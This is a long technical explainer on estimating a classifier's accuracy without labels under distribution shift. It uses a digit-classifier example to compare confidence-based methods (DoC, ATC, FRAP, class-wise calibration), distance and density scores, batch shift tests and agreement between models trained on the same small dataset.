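A network that has overfitted a few examples tends to be overconfident because of how it is trained. Training usually minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This penalty is 0.105 for p = 0.9, 0.010 for p = 0.99 and 0.001 for p = 0.999, so more confidence in a correct prediction always lowers it. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the penalty without learning anything more about digits, by multiplying its raw numbers z by a constant greater than 1. This leaves every prediction the same and pushes every confidence towards 1.

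Errors on the training set would limit this process. A training image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.001 adds a penalty of 6.9, as much as nearly 700 images classified correctly at p = 0.99. But a large network can easily fit 500 images without error, and then nothing in the training data limits its confidence. It still misclassifies 8% of held-out images, many of them with high confidence because its outputs are inflated on those images too.

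Temperature scaling undoes some of the inflation. It divides the raw numbers by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For the image to which the classifier gave 0.84 for "7", 0.11 for "1" and 0.05 spread evenly over the other eight digits, T = 1.5 lowers the probability of "7" to 0.64. The prediction is still 7, because dividing all the numbers by the same constant does not change which is largest.

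Li and colleagues choose the T that brings mean confidence on held-out source data as close as possible to accuracy on the same data. For the digit classifier, this T would lower mean source confidence from 0.96 to 0.92. Average confidence and DoC would then give the same estimate, because DoC would have no overconfidence left to subtract. Garg and colleagues point out that with two classes, temperature scaling does not change the ATC estimate, because it leaves the images in the same order of confidence. With more classes, it can change the order and therefore the estimate.

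The temperature, the DoC correction and the ATC threshold must all come from held-out images. The digit classifier is right on all 500 training images, so a temperature fitted to them would shrink towards zero to bring mean confidence up to 100%. Every confidence would then approach 100%, and average confidence would give an accuracy estimate near 100% on any target. An ATC threshold set on the training images would lie below the lowest confidence among them, so ATC would count only target images with even lower confidence as errors. DoC would be wrong even without a shift. If mean confidence is 99.5% on the training images and 96% on fresh source images, DoC would estimate accuracy on the fresh images as 100 − (99.5 − 96) = 96.5%, when the true figure is about 92%.

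Garg and colleagues use the same held-out set to choose the temperature and the threshold, so the owner can do the same with the 200 images. The threshold then depends on just 16 misclassified images, which adds considerable sampling error.

### How ATC performed in 2022

Garg and colleagues tested ATC by training networks on a source dataset and applying them unchanged to many target datasets. They used the target labels only to measure how far each estimate was from the true accuracy. Some targets were artificial, such as 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images (19 kinds of corruption at five strengths). Others were natural, including newly collected photographs, sketches, satellite images from later years and product reviews by new reviewers. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for some of these tests, averaged over four training runs. The results use temperature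 scaling, with confidence as the ATC score.

| Source data and type of target | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificial corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet photographs, new photographs and sketches | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 |
| MNIST digits, other digit collections | 14.81 | 14.56 | 2.40 |
| Living-17, same subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 3.95 |
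| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 |
| Nonliving-26, same subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 10.24 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 20.12 |

The MNIST row is closest to the digit case. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The targets were USPS (digits from American mail), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST with additional test digits). ATC was off by 2.4 points on average, compared with almost 15 for the other two methods. If that result held in the digit case, the owner should trust the 62% and disregard the 81% and 85%.

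A later test on the same three targets gave the opposite ranking. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports mean errors of 1.97 points for average confidence, 1.96 for DoC and 10.27 for ATC. Garg and colleagues used a fully connected network, while the later test used a small convolutional one, saved at several stages of training. Whatever the exact reason, the best method for digits evidently depends on the network as well as the images. The owner therefore cannot use either result to choose among 85%, 81% and 62%.

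Two rows of the table, one for Living-17 and one for Nonliving-26, involve new subpopulations. The classes are broad categories, such as dogs, and the target contains breeds absent from the training set. All the methods did much worse on these targets. ATC did better when its score was negative entropy, Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which takes all the class probabilities into account. But its error was still 11.39 points for Living-17 and 18.26 for Nonliving-26, too large to tell whether accuracy has fallen by, say, 10 points.

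Labelled data from other shifts helped only partly. Garg and colleagues fitted a line relating DoC estimates to true accuracy on corrupted and newly collected images of familiar subpopulations, then applied it to new subpopulations. This reduced DoC's error from 24.32 to 13.65 points on Living-17 and from 29.91 to 18.13 on Nonliving-26. The same drop in confidence corresponded to different losses of accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar subpopulations.

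Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simple model of a shortcut. Each input has a genuine feature, which always identifies the class, and a shortcut feature, which usually does. A linear classifier relies on both. It makes errors only on inputs for which the shortcut points to the wrong class, and all the inputs below the ATC threshold are also in this group. If the group doubles, both the errors and the low-confidence inputs double, and the estimate stays correct. The proof requires the distribution of inputs within the group to stay the same. If the genuine feature becomes weaker in the target data, confident errors can outnumber correct predictions with low confidence, and ATC then overestimates accuracy.

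### When the classifier is confidently wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a classifier can be confident and wrong. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 new images are European-style 1s with a long upstroke, and the classifier reads them as 7s with a confidence of 0.99. These images lower accuracy by 10 points, but they raise mean confidence and lie above the ATC threshold. All three estimates would therefore be the same or lower if the classifier had read them correctly but less confidently.

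*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* gives a geometric reason why average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. Average confidence counts 1 minus the confidence as the expected error on each input. If a label is written as probability 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, this number is the distance from the classifier's probabilities to the nearest possible label, where distance is the largest difference in any class. The nearest label is always the classifier's own prediction, so average confidence measures the error against the most favourable possible labels.

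In the same study, the researchers trained networks on eight recordings of radar echoes at sea and tested each network on 70 recordings from other hours. They averaged the estimation errors so that cases with high and low true error rates had equal weight. Average confidence was off by 32 points with two classes and 38 with five, DoC by 31 and 35, and ATC by 27 and 32. The estimates were worst where the networks performed worst.

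The errors were smaller for chest X-rays. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, on each of three public collections of between 112,000 and 223,000 images. They tested each classifier on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two. Averaged over the methods, estimated accuracy was off by 0.7 percentage points on images from the same collection and by about 5 points on images from the others. An error of 5 points might be small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a 3-point decline.

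Flühmann and colleagues then introduced a shortcut by adding two white vertical bars to the sides of some X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars agreed with the diagnosis, meaning they were present if the patient had fluid around the lungs and absent if not. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 100% in test sets of 1,000 images, keeping the class proportions fixed. As the bars became misleading for more patients, accuracy fell. The estimates also fell, but by too little, so they overstated accuracy. When the bars agreed with the diagnosis more often than in training, the estimates were too low.

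This experiment closely resembles the shortcut model of Garg and colleagues, in which ATC is provably accurate. With real X-rays and a deep network, ATC did better than the other methods but still overestimated accuracy when the bars misled the classifier. The estimates moved in the right direction because the classifier was less confident on the misleading images. The digit classifier's drop in mean confidence from 0.96 to 0.85 is also a reason to suspect a loss of accuracy, but the true loss may be larger than any of the three estimates implies.

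### Recalibration, predicted classes and an outside reference

Later methods try to improve on confidence alone, for example by recalibrating it for the target data. This can be necessary even under covariate shift. Suppose half the source images with a confidence of 0.9 are neat digits, which the classifier gets right 98% of the time, and half are smudged digits, which it gets right 82% of the time, so its accuracy on the whole group is 90%. If smudged digits make up three quarters of this group in the target data, its accuracy falls to 0.25 × 98% + 0.75 × 82% = 86%, although its confidence is still 0.9.

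*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which adjusts the probabilities for such changes. It learns the adjustment from the data and needs only the original classifier's outputs, not its inner workings. Calibrated probabilities also give an estimate of the whole confusion matrix. An input that the classifier assigns to the positive class with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false positive, and the estimate adds up these fractions. PAPE did better than the methods it was compared with across more than 900 combinations of datasets and models built from US census data. However, it is designed for two-class problems with tabular data, and it still assumes covariate shift, so it would not detect the misread European inputs.

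**The mix of predicted classes** can show errors that confidence misses. If the digit classifier predicts "7" for 30% of the target images and only 10% are really sevens, at least 20% of its predictions must be wrong, however confident they are. The radar study uses this by pairing each output with one of the labels from the source data so that the total distance is as small as possible. Excess predicted sevens have to be paired with other digits, which raises the estimated error. The average error of the estimates fell to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the number of classes, and a version with a threshold reduced it to between 2 and 6. Both versions assume that the class proportions are the same in source and target, so if a batch really contains 30% sevens, they count errors that do not exist.

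Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, look for a single number that is high only when predictions are both confident and spread over the classes. Put the classifier's probabilities in a table with one row per image and one column per class. Their preferred score is the nuclear norm of this table, which is the sum of its singular values (a standard measure of how much a matrix varies in independent directions), divided by √(n × min(n, k)) for n images and k classes. With ten classes, three extreme cases show how it behaves:

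| Predictions | Mean confidence | Scaled nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, and equally spread over the ten classes | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Certain, and all for the same class | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Probability 0.1 for every class | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Mean confidence is identical in the first two cases, although a classifier that calls every image a seven is clearly broken.

Deng and colleagues measured how closely each score follows accuracy across many target datasets, using R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to the score explains. The average R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC and 0.865 for DoC. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on one of the four groups of tests, which used three-dimensional corruptions such as fog, but its R² was only 0.461 for one network that classifies birds.

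Even when R² is high, a scaled norm of 0.7 does not mean 70% accuracy. To convert the score to an accuracy, the owner would need a line fitted to labelled data with various shifts. They could create such data by blurring or otherwise distorting the 200 held-out images, whose labels are known. In the experiments, lines fitted to artificial corruptions also worked well for several natural datasets. But Garg and colleagues had difficulties with new subpopulations, so this approach may not work for every kind of target. The nuclear norm also becomes less reliable when the classes are very unequal in size. In the tests, this happened when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC continued to follow accuracy.

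**A second model** can disagree with the classifier when the classifier is confidently wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues propose Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), which uses CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. FRAP rescales CLIP's outputs with a temperature that makes them resemble the classifier's probabilities, then averages the two sets, giving more weight to the more confident model. An image's score is the sum, over all classes, of the classifier's probability times the averaged probability. As in ATC, a threshold set on held-out source data turns the scores into an accuracy estimate.

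Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "1". If CLIP gives the same probabilities, the averages are also 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If CLIP gives 0.1 to "7" and 0.9 to "1", the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and the score drops to 0.50. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 in both cases, so ATC could not distinguish them.

Over 18 groups of tests, FRAP had a mean error of 6.53 points, against 8.45 for ATC, 12.70 for DoC and 12.30 for average confidence. The next best method, which also compares the classifier's outputs with the source class proportions, had an only slightly larger error of 6.72. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, FRAP's mean error rose to 8.10, still lower than ATC's, so some of the improvement does not come from CLIP. On the MNIST targets, FRAP was off by 12.42 points, a much larger error than that of average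 confidence. FRAP's results depend on how well the reference model generalises, and a model trained on captioned web images may be inaccurate on unusual handwriting or X-rays.

### Class-wise methods and label shift

A single temperature, correction or threshold treats all classes alike, which is a problem if the classifier is overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose 90% of a classifier's predictions on source data are for a common class, with a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%. The other 10% are for a rare class, with a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 70%. Overall, mean confidence is 91.5% and accuracy is 88%, so DoC subtracts 3.5 points. Now suppose half the target predictions are for the rare class, but mean confidence and accuracy within each class are unchanged. Overall mean confidence falls to 77.5%, so DoC estimates accuracy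 at 74%, but the true accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80%.

A class-wise version of DoC gets this right because it subtracts 5 points from the predictions for the common class and adds 10 to those for the rare class. MOVAL, a software tool that Li and colleagues describe in their paper on safe deployment, also makes temperature scaling and ATC class-wise by using a separate temperature or threshold for each predicted class. They tested it with 197 shifts on two image collections with very unequal classes and on photographs of skin lesions from several institutions. Class-wise calibration reduced the mean error of DoC from 10.40 to 9.76 points and that of ATC from 4.38 to 3.50. ATC after temperature scaling improved most, from 4.45 to 2.93.

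These gains require enough held-out errors in each class. The digit classifier made 16 errors across ten classes, so each threshold would depend on one or two errors, and some classes may have none. MOVAL can instead use one setting for a group of classes, by default those that the classifier predicts about equally often. Grouping classes this way is probably the most the owner could do with 200 images.

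Flühmann and colleagues use class-wise thresholds to estimate measures other than overall accuracy, which can hide a medical classifier's failure to find the disease. They separately estimate the shares of positive and negative predictions that are correct. Multiplying each share by the number of predictions of that kind gives an estimated confusion matrix, from which they calculate measures such as recall, the share of sick patients whom the classifier identifies. Across the three X-ray collections, the class-wise version of ATC gave the best estimates overall. It made little difference in the experiment with the white bars, which had misled the classifier about both sick and healthy patients. They also tried ordinary and class-wise temperature scaling and found no conclusive improvement.

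All the methods gave poor estimates when Flühmann and colleagues changed the class proportions. In the source data, 38% of the X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The researchers drew test sets in which this share ranged from 5% to 95%, without altering the images. Estimates were close to the true values at 38% and became less accurate as the share rose or fell. Class-wise methods captured more of the change in measures that depend on how common the disease is, such as precision, but their errors were still large. For recall and other measures that should have stayed constant, they were less accurate than the simpler versions.

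The earlier example with inputs of types a and b shows why. Suppose the classifier's confidence matches its source accuracy, which is 75% for type b (assigned to class 1) and 87.5% for type a (assigned to class 0). When type b rises to 78% of the inputs, average confidence, DoC and class-wise DoC all give 77.75%, which is correct under covariate shift. Under label shift, however, true accuracy is 86%. Because class 1 is more common, predictions of class 1 are right 92% of the time (0.72/0.78) and predictions of class 0 only 64% of the time (0.14/0.22). Class-wise methods correct the confidence separately for each *predicted* class, but they still assume that the share of correct predictions within each class is the same as on the source data, and label shift changes that share.

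MOVAL has the same weakness. When Li and colleagues applied a classifier to a target that contained only the two rarest of ten classes, class-wise calibration reduced the mean error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. They advise using MOVAL when the class definitions and the population are unchanged, and say it generally works best when the class proportions are similar too. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the result on a small labelled sample from the target.

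Where label shift is a plausible assumption, the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues is a better choice. It reuses the classifier's accuracy on each *true* class, which label shift leaves unchanged, and in the example it gives the correct estimate of 86%. Neither method can correct for errors that the classifier makes with high confidence on a new kind of image, such as the European ones.

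## Measuring how far the new data lie from the training data

When the digit classifier misreads an image with a confidence of 0.99, the owner cannot detect the error from the classifier's outputs. The owner can also check whether the new images resemble the 500 training images. Several reliability scores do this, some for single inputs and some for whole batches. They are good at detecting unusual inputs but much worse at detecting wrong predictions.

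### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced a score that compares an input's distances to the different classes. The first step removes training examples that may be outliers. Within each class, the algorithm measures the distance from each example to its k-th nearest neighbour (the experiments use k = 10) and drops a chosen share α of the examples, those with the largest distances. The second step computes

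trust score = distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class / distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.

A score below 1 means that the input lies closer to another class than to the predicted one.

Suppose two measurements describe each digit image. The training set has four 1s, at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and five 7s, at (6, 5), (6, 6), (7, 5), (7, 6) and (3, 3). The last 7 lies far from the others, so with α = 0.2 and a small k the first step removes it. The classifier labels a new image at (3, 2) as a 7. The nearest 1, at (2, 2), is 1 away, and the nearest remaining 7, at (6, 5), is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 away. The trust score is 1/4.24 = 0.24, a strong warning. If the first step had kept the stray 7, the nearest 7 would also be 1 away, and the score would be an unremarkable 1.0.

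Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a low trust score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class, and a high score means it probably agrees. They point out that this does not guarantee that the score will detect errors, because even the best classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. The guarantee also covers only the source data. For example, a European 1 with a long upstroke lies among the American 7s in the training set, so the wrong prediction "7" gets a high trust score.

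On five benchmark datasets with few features, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than confidence did. On images, including the MNIST digits, it brought little or no improvement. Jiang and colleagues also tried measuring distances between activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to a prediction. They used activations from the later layers, but the choice of layer made little difference.

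### The SWIF(r) reliability score

Because the trust score is a ratio, it can fail to distinguish an ambiguous input from one unlike the training data. A point midway between the 1s and the 7s scores about 1, and so does a point extremely far from both. In *Enabling interpretable machine learning for biological data with reliability scores*, Ahlquist, Sugden and Ramachandran (2023) offer a score that measures resemblance to the training data in absolute terms.

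Their score belongs to SWIF(r), a classifier first developed for genetics. SWIF(r) is generative, meaning that it learns how the inputs of each class are distributed and then works out which class is most likely to have produced a new input. Its class probabilities must add up to 1, so an input unlike any class can still get a high probability for the least bad option. The SWIF(r) reliability score (SRS) leaves out this last step and uses the densities themselves:

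SRS = log₁₀ max over classes of Σⱼ f(xⱼ | class) Πᵢ≠ⱼ f(xᵢ | xⱼ, class).

Here xⱼ is the value of attribute j and f is a density learned from the training data. Each term of the sum multiplies the density of one attribute by the densities of all the other attributes given that one. The score therefore takes pairs of attributes into account, so a patient whose height and weight are both ordinary can get a low score if the combination is rare.

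With a single attribute, the SRS is just the logarithm of the highest class density. Ahlquist and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that follow normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The formula gives these values:

| Input | Probability of class 2 | SRS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −5.1 |
| 3 | almost 1 | −21.4 |

The classifier assigns almost all the probability to class 2 at both input 1 and input 3, although input 3 is ten standard deviations from the centre of that class. Only the SRS distinguishes the two inputs. SRS values are comparable only within one trained model, so no single threshold works for all models.

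Ahlquist and colleagues used the score to reveal a systematic mismatch in data from the UK Biobank, a large British collection of health records. They trained SWIF(r) to distinguish people with elevated blood sugar from those with normal blood sugar, using 22 measurements such as cholesterol and blood pressure. The training set held 1,600 men of European ancestry, half of them with elevated blood sugar. They then scored 800 other men and 800 women from each blood-sugar group. Women had lower average scores than men in both the normal group (p = 5 × 10⁻³⁴) and the elevated group (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴). The classifier also put too many women in the elevated group.

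In a second experiment, they trained the classifier on men and women of European ancestry and tested it on people of African ancestry. Average scores were again lower (p = 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ for normal and 6 × 10⁻⁶ for elevated blood sugar), and this time the classifier put too many people in the normal group.

The p-values are tiny partly because the groups are large. The groups' average scores differ by about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations, so the distributions overlap heavily and the mismatch is clear only in the group averages.

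### Tests on whole batches

A batch test doesn't need densities for the inputs, because it can compare the distribution of any score. Sun and Lampert, in *KS(conf)*, apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to confidence. For each value c, they compute the share of source images with confidence of at most c and the same share for the new batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any c. If the source sample is much larger than the batch, the test reports a shift when

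gap > √(−0.5 ln(α/2) / m),

where m is the number of images in the batch and α is now the accepted rate of false alarms. For m = 2,000 and α = 1%, the threshold is 0.036.

The owner of the digit classifier can't use this formula, because the 200 held-out source images are fewer than the 2,000 new ones. With this formula, sampling error in the 200 images would cause a false alarm more than 90% of the time, even if the new images came from the source. The two-sample version of the test replaces 1/m with 1/m + 1/200, which raises the test's threshold to 0.12. In this case, 8% of source images and 38% of target images fall below the ATC threshold, so the gap is at least 0.30 and the distribution of confidence has clearly changed.

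Sun and Lampert showed five networks trained on ImageNet photographs of ten kinds of animal that were not among the training classes. With batches of 1,000 images of one kind and a 1% false-alarm rate, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected all ten. A simpler test, which looks for a drop in mean confidence, completely missed the blue whales, bobcats, seals and sheep. The networks were more confident about bobcats than about familiar images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also detected a simulated camera stuck on one image, often a harmless-looking one, from as few as 30 copies.

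Confidence can still fail to reveal severe damage to the images. When Sun and Lampert turned 80% of the pixels black or white at random, one network, NASNetAlarge, had much the same distribution of confidence as on clean images, and reliable detection took 1,000 images. When they replaced every pixel, the network's average confidence was higher than on real photographs, and it labelled all the images "window screen". With a large enough batch, by contrast, the test will detect any difference, however trivial.

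**Features** give a more detailed comparison than a single confidence value. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shift on several datasets. The best approach used a pre-trained classifier to reduce each input to a shorter list of numbers, then applied a two-sample test to them. For the digits, the owner could run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities. Each test can raise a false alarm, so each test's false-alarm rate must be 0.1% to keep the overall rate at 1% or less. This raises the threshold from 0.12 to 0.14.

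Testing each number separately misses changes in how the numbers vary together. To catch these, the owner can train a second classifier to tell source from target images, as in importance weighting, and check whether it does better than chance on images it has not seen. For tabular data, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) applies this kind of test to feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A feature the model ignores contributes nothing, so a change in that feature alone raises no alarm. In the paper's comparisons, attributions were more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than the data distributions were.

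### What a small training set does to these scores

Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in the mean of only one feature, and every feature varies independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. With two features, the average squared distance between two examples is 4 if they belong to the same class and 8 if they don't. With 784 features, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, the averages are 1,568 and 1,572. The typical distances differ by about 0.1%, so trust scores cluster near 1.

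Adding training data shortens the distance to the nearest training example only slowly when the data have many dimensions. Halving the typical distance takes about four times as many examples in two dimensions, but about a million times as many in 20. Real images need fewer extra examples than their number of pixels would suggest, because the pixels are far from independent. Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the first step of their method depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, even if there is some noise in all the others. Still, 50 training images of a digit cover little of the variation in handwriting, so an ordinary new image of that digit may have no close neighbour.

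Measuring distances between a network's activations reduces the number of dimensions, but overfitting can distort those distances. A network that has overfitted 500 training images may place them in tight clusters and scatter new images from the same source around the edges. If the owner used the training images as the standard for normal distances, every new batch would look shifted. The owner should therefore measure how far the 200 held-out images lie from the training images, and compare the target images' distances with those.

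Density estimates also become less reliable as the number of attributes grows. SWIF(r) fits a density to every pair of attributes in each class. In the Biobank experiments, 22 attributes gave 231 pairs, and their densities were estimated from 800 people per class. With 784 pixels there would be about 307,000 pairs, and their densities would be estimated from some 50 images per class. Ahlquist and colleagues recommend the SRS for a small to moderate number of attributes.

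A small training set can be enough if the features are few and meaningful. In another experiment, Ahlquist and colleagues trained SWIF(r) on seven measurements of wheat seeds, with 35 seeds from each of two varieties. Seeds of a third variety had lower SRS values (p < 10⁻⁸), although the classifier usually assigned them to one of the known varieties with a probability above 90%. The SRS distinguished the third variety even when it was intermediate between the other two.

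### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

None of these methods measures accuracy. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that people who monitor classifiers want to catch wrong predictions but detect unusual inputs instead. A classifier can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one. In one of their examples, brightening a set of photographs lowered a network's accuracy by about 13%. The network still classified more than 80% of them correctly, so a detector that rejected them all would mostly reject correct predictions.

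Even a perfect detector would not solve this. Guérin and colleagues simulated one, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the source. They tested it with two networks on 27 collections of unusual images, each mixed with ordinary test images. When the unusual images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because these errors were on ordinary images. When the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

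Suppose a digit classifier makes 80 errors on 1,000 ordinary images and 300 errors on 1,000 unusual ones. A detector that flags all the unusual images and none of the ordinary ones would catch 300 of the 380 errors, but 700 of its 1,000 warnings would be about correct predictions.

Whole batches can also change without loss of accuracy, as with the mild image corruption that Dadalto and colleagues mention. If the new source contained more 1s, and the classifier were 92% accurate on every digit, a two-sample test would detect the change in a large enough batch while accuracy stayed at 92%. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues studied a natural shift using 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took before and after COVID-19 emerged. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring chest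 X-ray classifiers, their results show that measures of change in the images and outputs can change differently from overall performance.

**A classifier can also fail on inputs that look typical.** In the Biobank experiment on ancestry, people with elevated blood sugar differed less from people with normal blood sugar in the African-ancestry group than in the European one. Many people of African ancestry with elevated blood sugar therefore resembled typical members of the normal class, and the classifier labelled them as normal. The group's average SRS was lower, but Ahlquist and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot identify individuals misclassified for this reason. The size of the drop was also a poor guide to the harm, because average scores fell by similar amounts for women and for people of African ancestry, but the classifier's predictions were more distorted for people of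 African ancestry.

When Ahlquist and colleagues added the missing group and trained SWIF(r) on both ancestries, the difference in scores was no longer significant for people with elevated blood sugar. But the new classifier was only slightly better on the African-ancestry group and worse on the European one. Its training data now resembled the test data more closely, yet the 22 measurements may relate to blood sugar differently in the two groups.

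An input's distance from the training data may not even show whether the input is unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that methods based on a classifier's features treat a large distance in those features as if it meant that the input came from another distribution. A classifier doesn't need features that don't help separate its classes, so a digit classifier may place the letter O among the zeros because nothing in its training data required it to tell them apart. They argue that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

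Guérin and colleagues suggest a modest improvement, building the detector only from training examples that the classifier gets right. For one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without a higher proportion of false warnings. It cannot help the owner of the digit classifier, because that classifier gets all 500 training images right.

### Replicating three error detectors

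Some tools aim at wrong predictions directly, by looking inside the network. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to replicate two of them and adapted a third to the purpose:

- SelfChecker (2021) estimates the density of each class at several layers of the network, and warns if most of these layers favour a different class from the final prediction.
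- DeepInfer (2024) works backwards from the network's output to derive conditions that the input should meet, and warns if an input violates too many of them.
- Prophecy (2019) learns rules that link patterns of activation to correct and incorrect predictions.

Pinconschi and colleagues reproduced SelfChecker's results on the one network its developers had supplied, an image classifier for CIFAR-10. It caught 64% of the errors and gave false alarms on 3% of the correct predictions. They also reproduced DeepInfer's main results for eight classifiers of diabetes and house-price data, but not for 21 classifiers of bank-marketing and credit data. They traced the discrepancies to duplicated scripts, one of which lacked part of the code, and to values that the scripts read from a file instead of computing. The researchers had to modify SelfChecker to run it on tables and DeepInfer to run it on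 images.

They then compared the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection of errors and 0 for guessing. On tabular data, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On the images, SelfChecker scored 0.68, DeepInfer 0.62 and Prophecy 0.06. Prophecy reached 0.50 on the images when its training data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions.

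This ranking is doubtful because the published counts are inconsistent. The image classifier made 1,955 errors, so the errors each tool caught and missed should add up to 1,955. They do in the SelfChecker replication, but in the comparison they add up to 4,401 for DeepInfer and 1,860 for Prophecy. The first bank-marketing classifier made 202 errors, but the totals are 648 for DeepInfer, 538 for SelfChecker and 232 for Prophecy. The tools were evidently not scored on the same errors. The finding that the original results were hard to reproduce does not depend on these counts.

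Pinconschi and colleagues also note that such tools apply mainly to inputs that follow the training distribution, so even a sound ranking might not hold after a shift. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) later compared other methods on inputs from inside and outside the training distribution. They accept a prediction only if the input passes one threshold for unusualness and another for confidence. Adding the unusualness threshold helped clearly when the unusual inputs were very different from the source, but only marginally when they were similar. The study counts every accepted outlier as an error, so it does not show how well using both thresholds works on new data with the same classes, such as the 2,000 digits.

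### When to start with distance

A distance score is the right first check when the main concern is that new inputs are unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Typical causes are inverted colours, blank scans, a frozen camera and objects of an unknown class. The check is most useful when each input consists of a few meaningful measurements. It needs no assumption about how labels have changed, because it does not estimate accuracy.

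Measuring these distances also tests whether the source and target inputs overlap, as importance weighting for covariate shift requires. If 10% of the new digits lie farther from the training images than almost any held-out image does, the owner should look at those digits before trusting any accuracy estimate for the batch. If the distances look normal, the owner has less reason to suspect a faulty scanner or a kind of input missing from the training data, but the new writers' 1s may still lie close to the old writers' 7s.

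## Comparing several models trained on the same small dataset

Distances measure whether the new digits look unfamiliar, but not whether the 500 training images are enough to determine their classes. To check that, the owner can train a second classifier on the same images, with the same procedure but a different random start, and count how often the two disagree, which requires no labels. In the digit case, the two models predict different classes for 10% of the held-out source images and 46% of the target images.

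This check suits small training sets because many different rules can fit a few examples. One training run may rely on the slant of a stroke and another on its thickness. If slant and thickness are correlated in the source data, both models do well there and mostly agree. If new writers combine them differently, the two rules give different answers. Park and Jung's seed classifiers behaved similarly. With one variant of the training procedure, the runs differed far more on the new camera's images than on source images.

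### What disagreement proves

Suppose every image has one right label. If one model calls an image a 1 and the other calls it a 7, at least one of them is wrong, so each disagreement adds at least one error to their combined total. This gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates on a set of images and d is their disagreement rate on the same images. For the 2,000 target images, the two error rates add up to at least 46%, so their average is at least 23%. If the second model, like the first, is wrong on 8% of held-out source images, the pair's average error is at least 15 points higher on the target than on the source.

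The argument requires no assumption about the shift, so it holds even for concept shift. It is also consistent with the example of Anna and Ben. Anna's labels match the deployed classifier's predictions, so by her labels it makes no errors and the second model is wrong on 46% of the images. The average error rate of the two models is then exactly 23%, so no better general bound on the average is possible.

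Anna's labels also show the main limitation, which is that the bound applies to the pair, so the deployed classifier could be right every time. Average confidence put the deployed classifier's accuracy at 85%, and DoC put it at 81%. Given the bound, these estimates can be right only if the second model's accuracy is at most 69% or 73%, respectively. A gap that large between two models trained with the same procedure is possible, since some of Park and Jung's runs must have differed by as much, but the owner has no reason to think that the deployed classifier is the better one.

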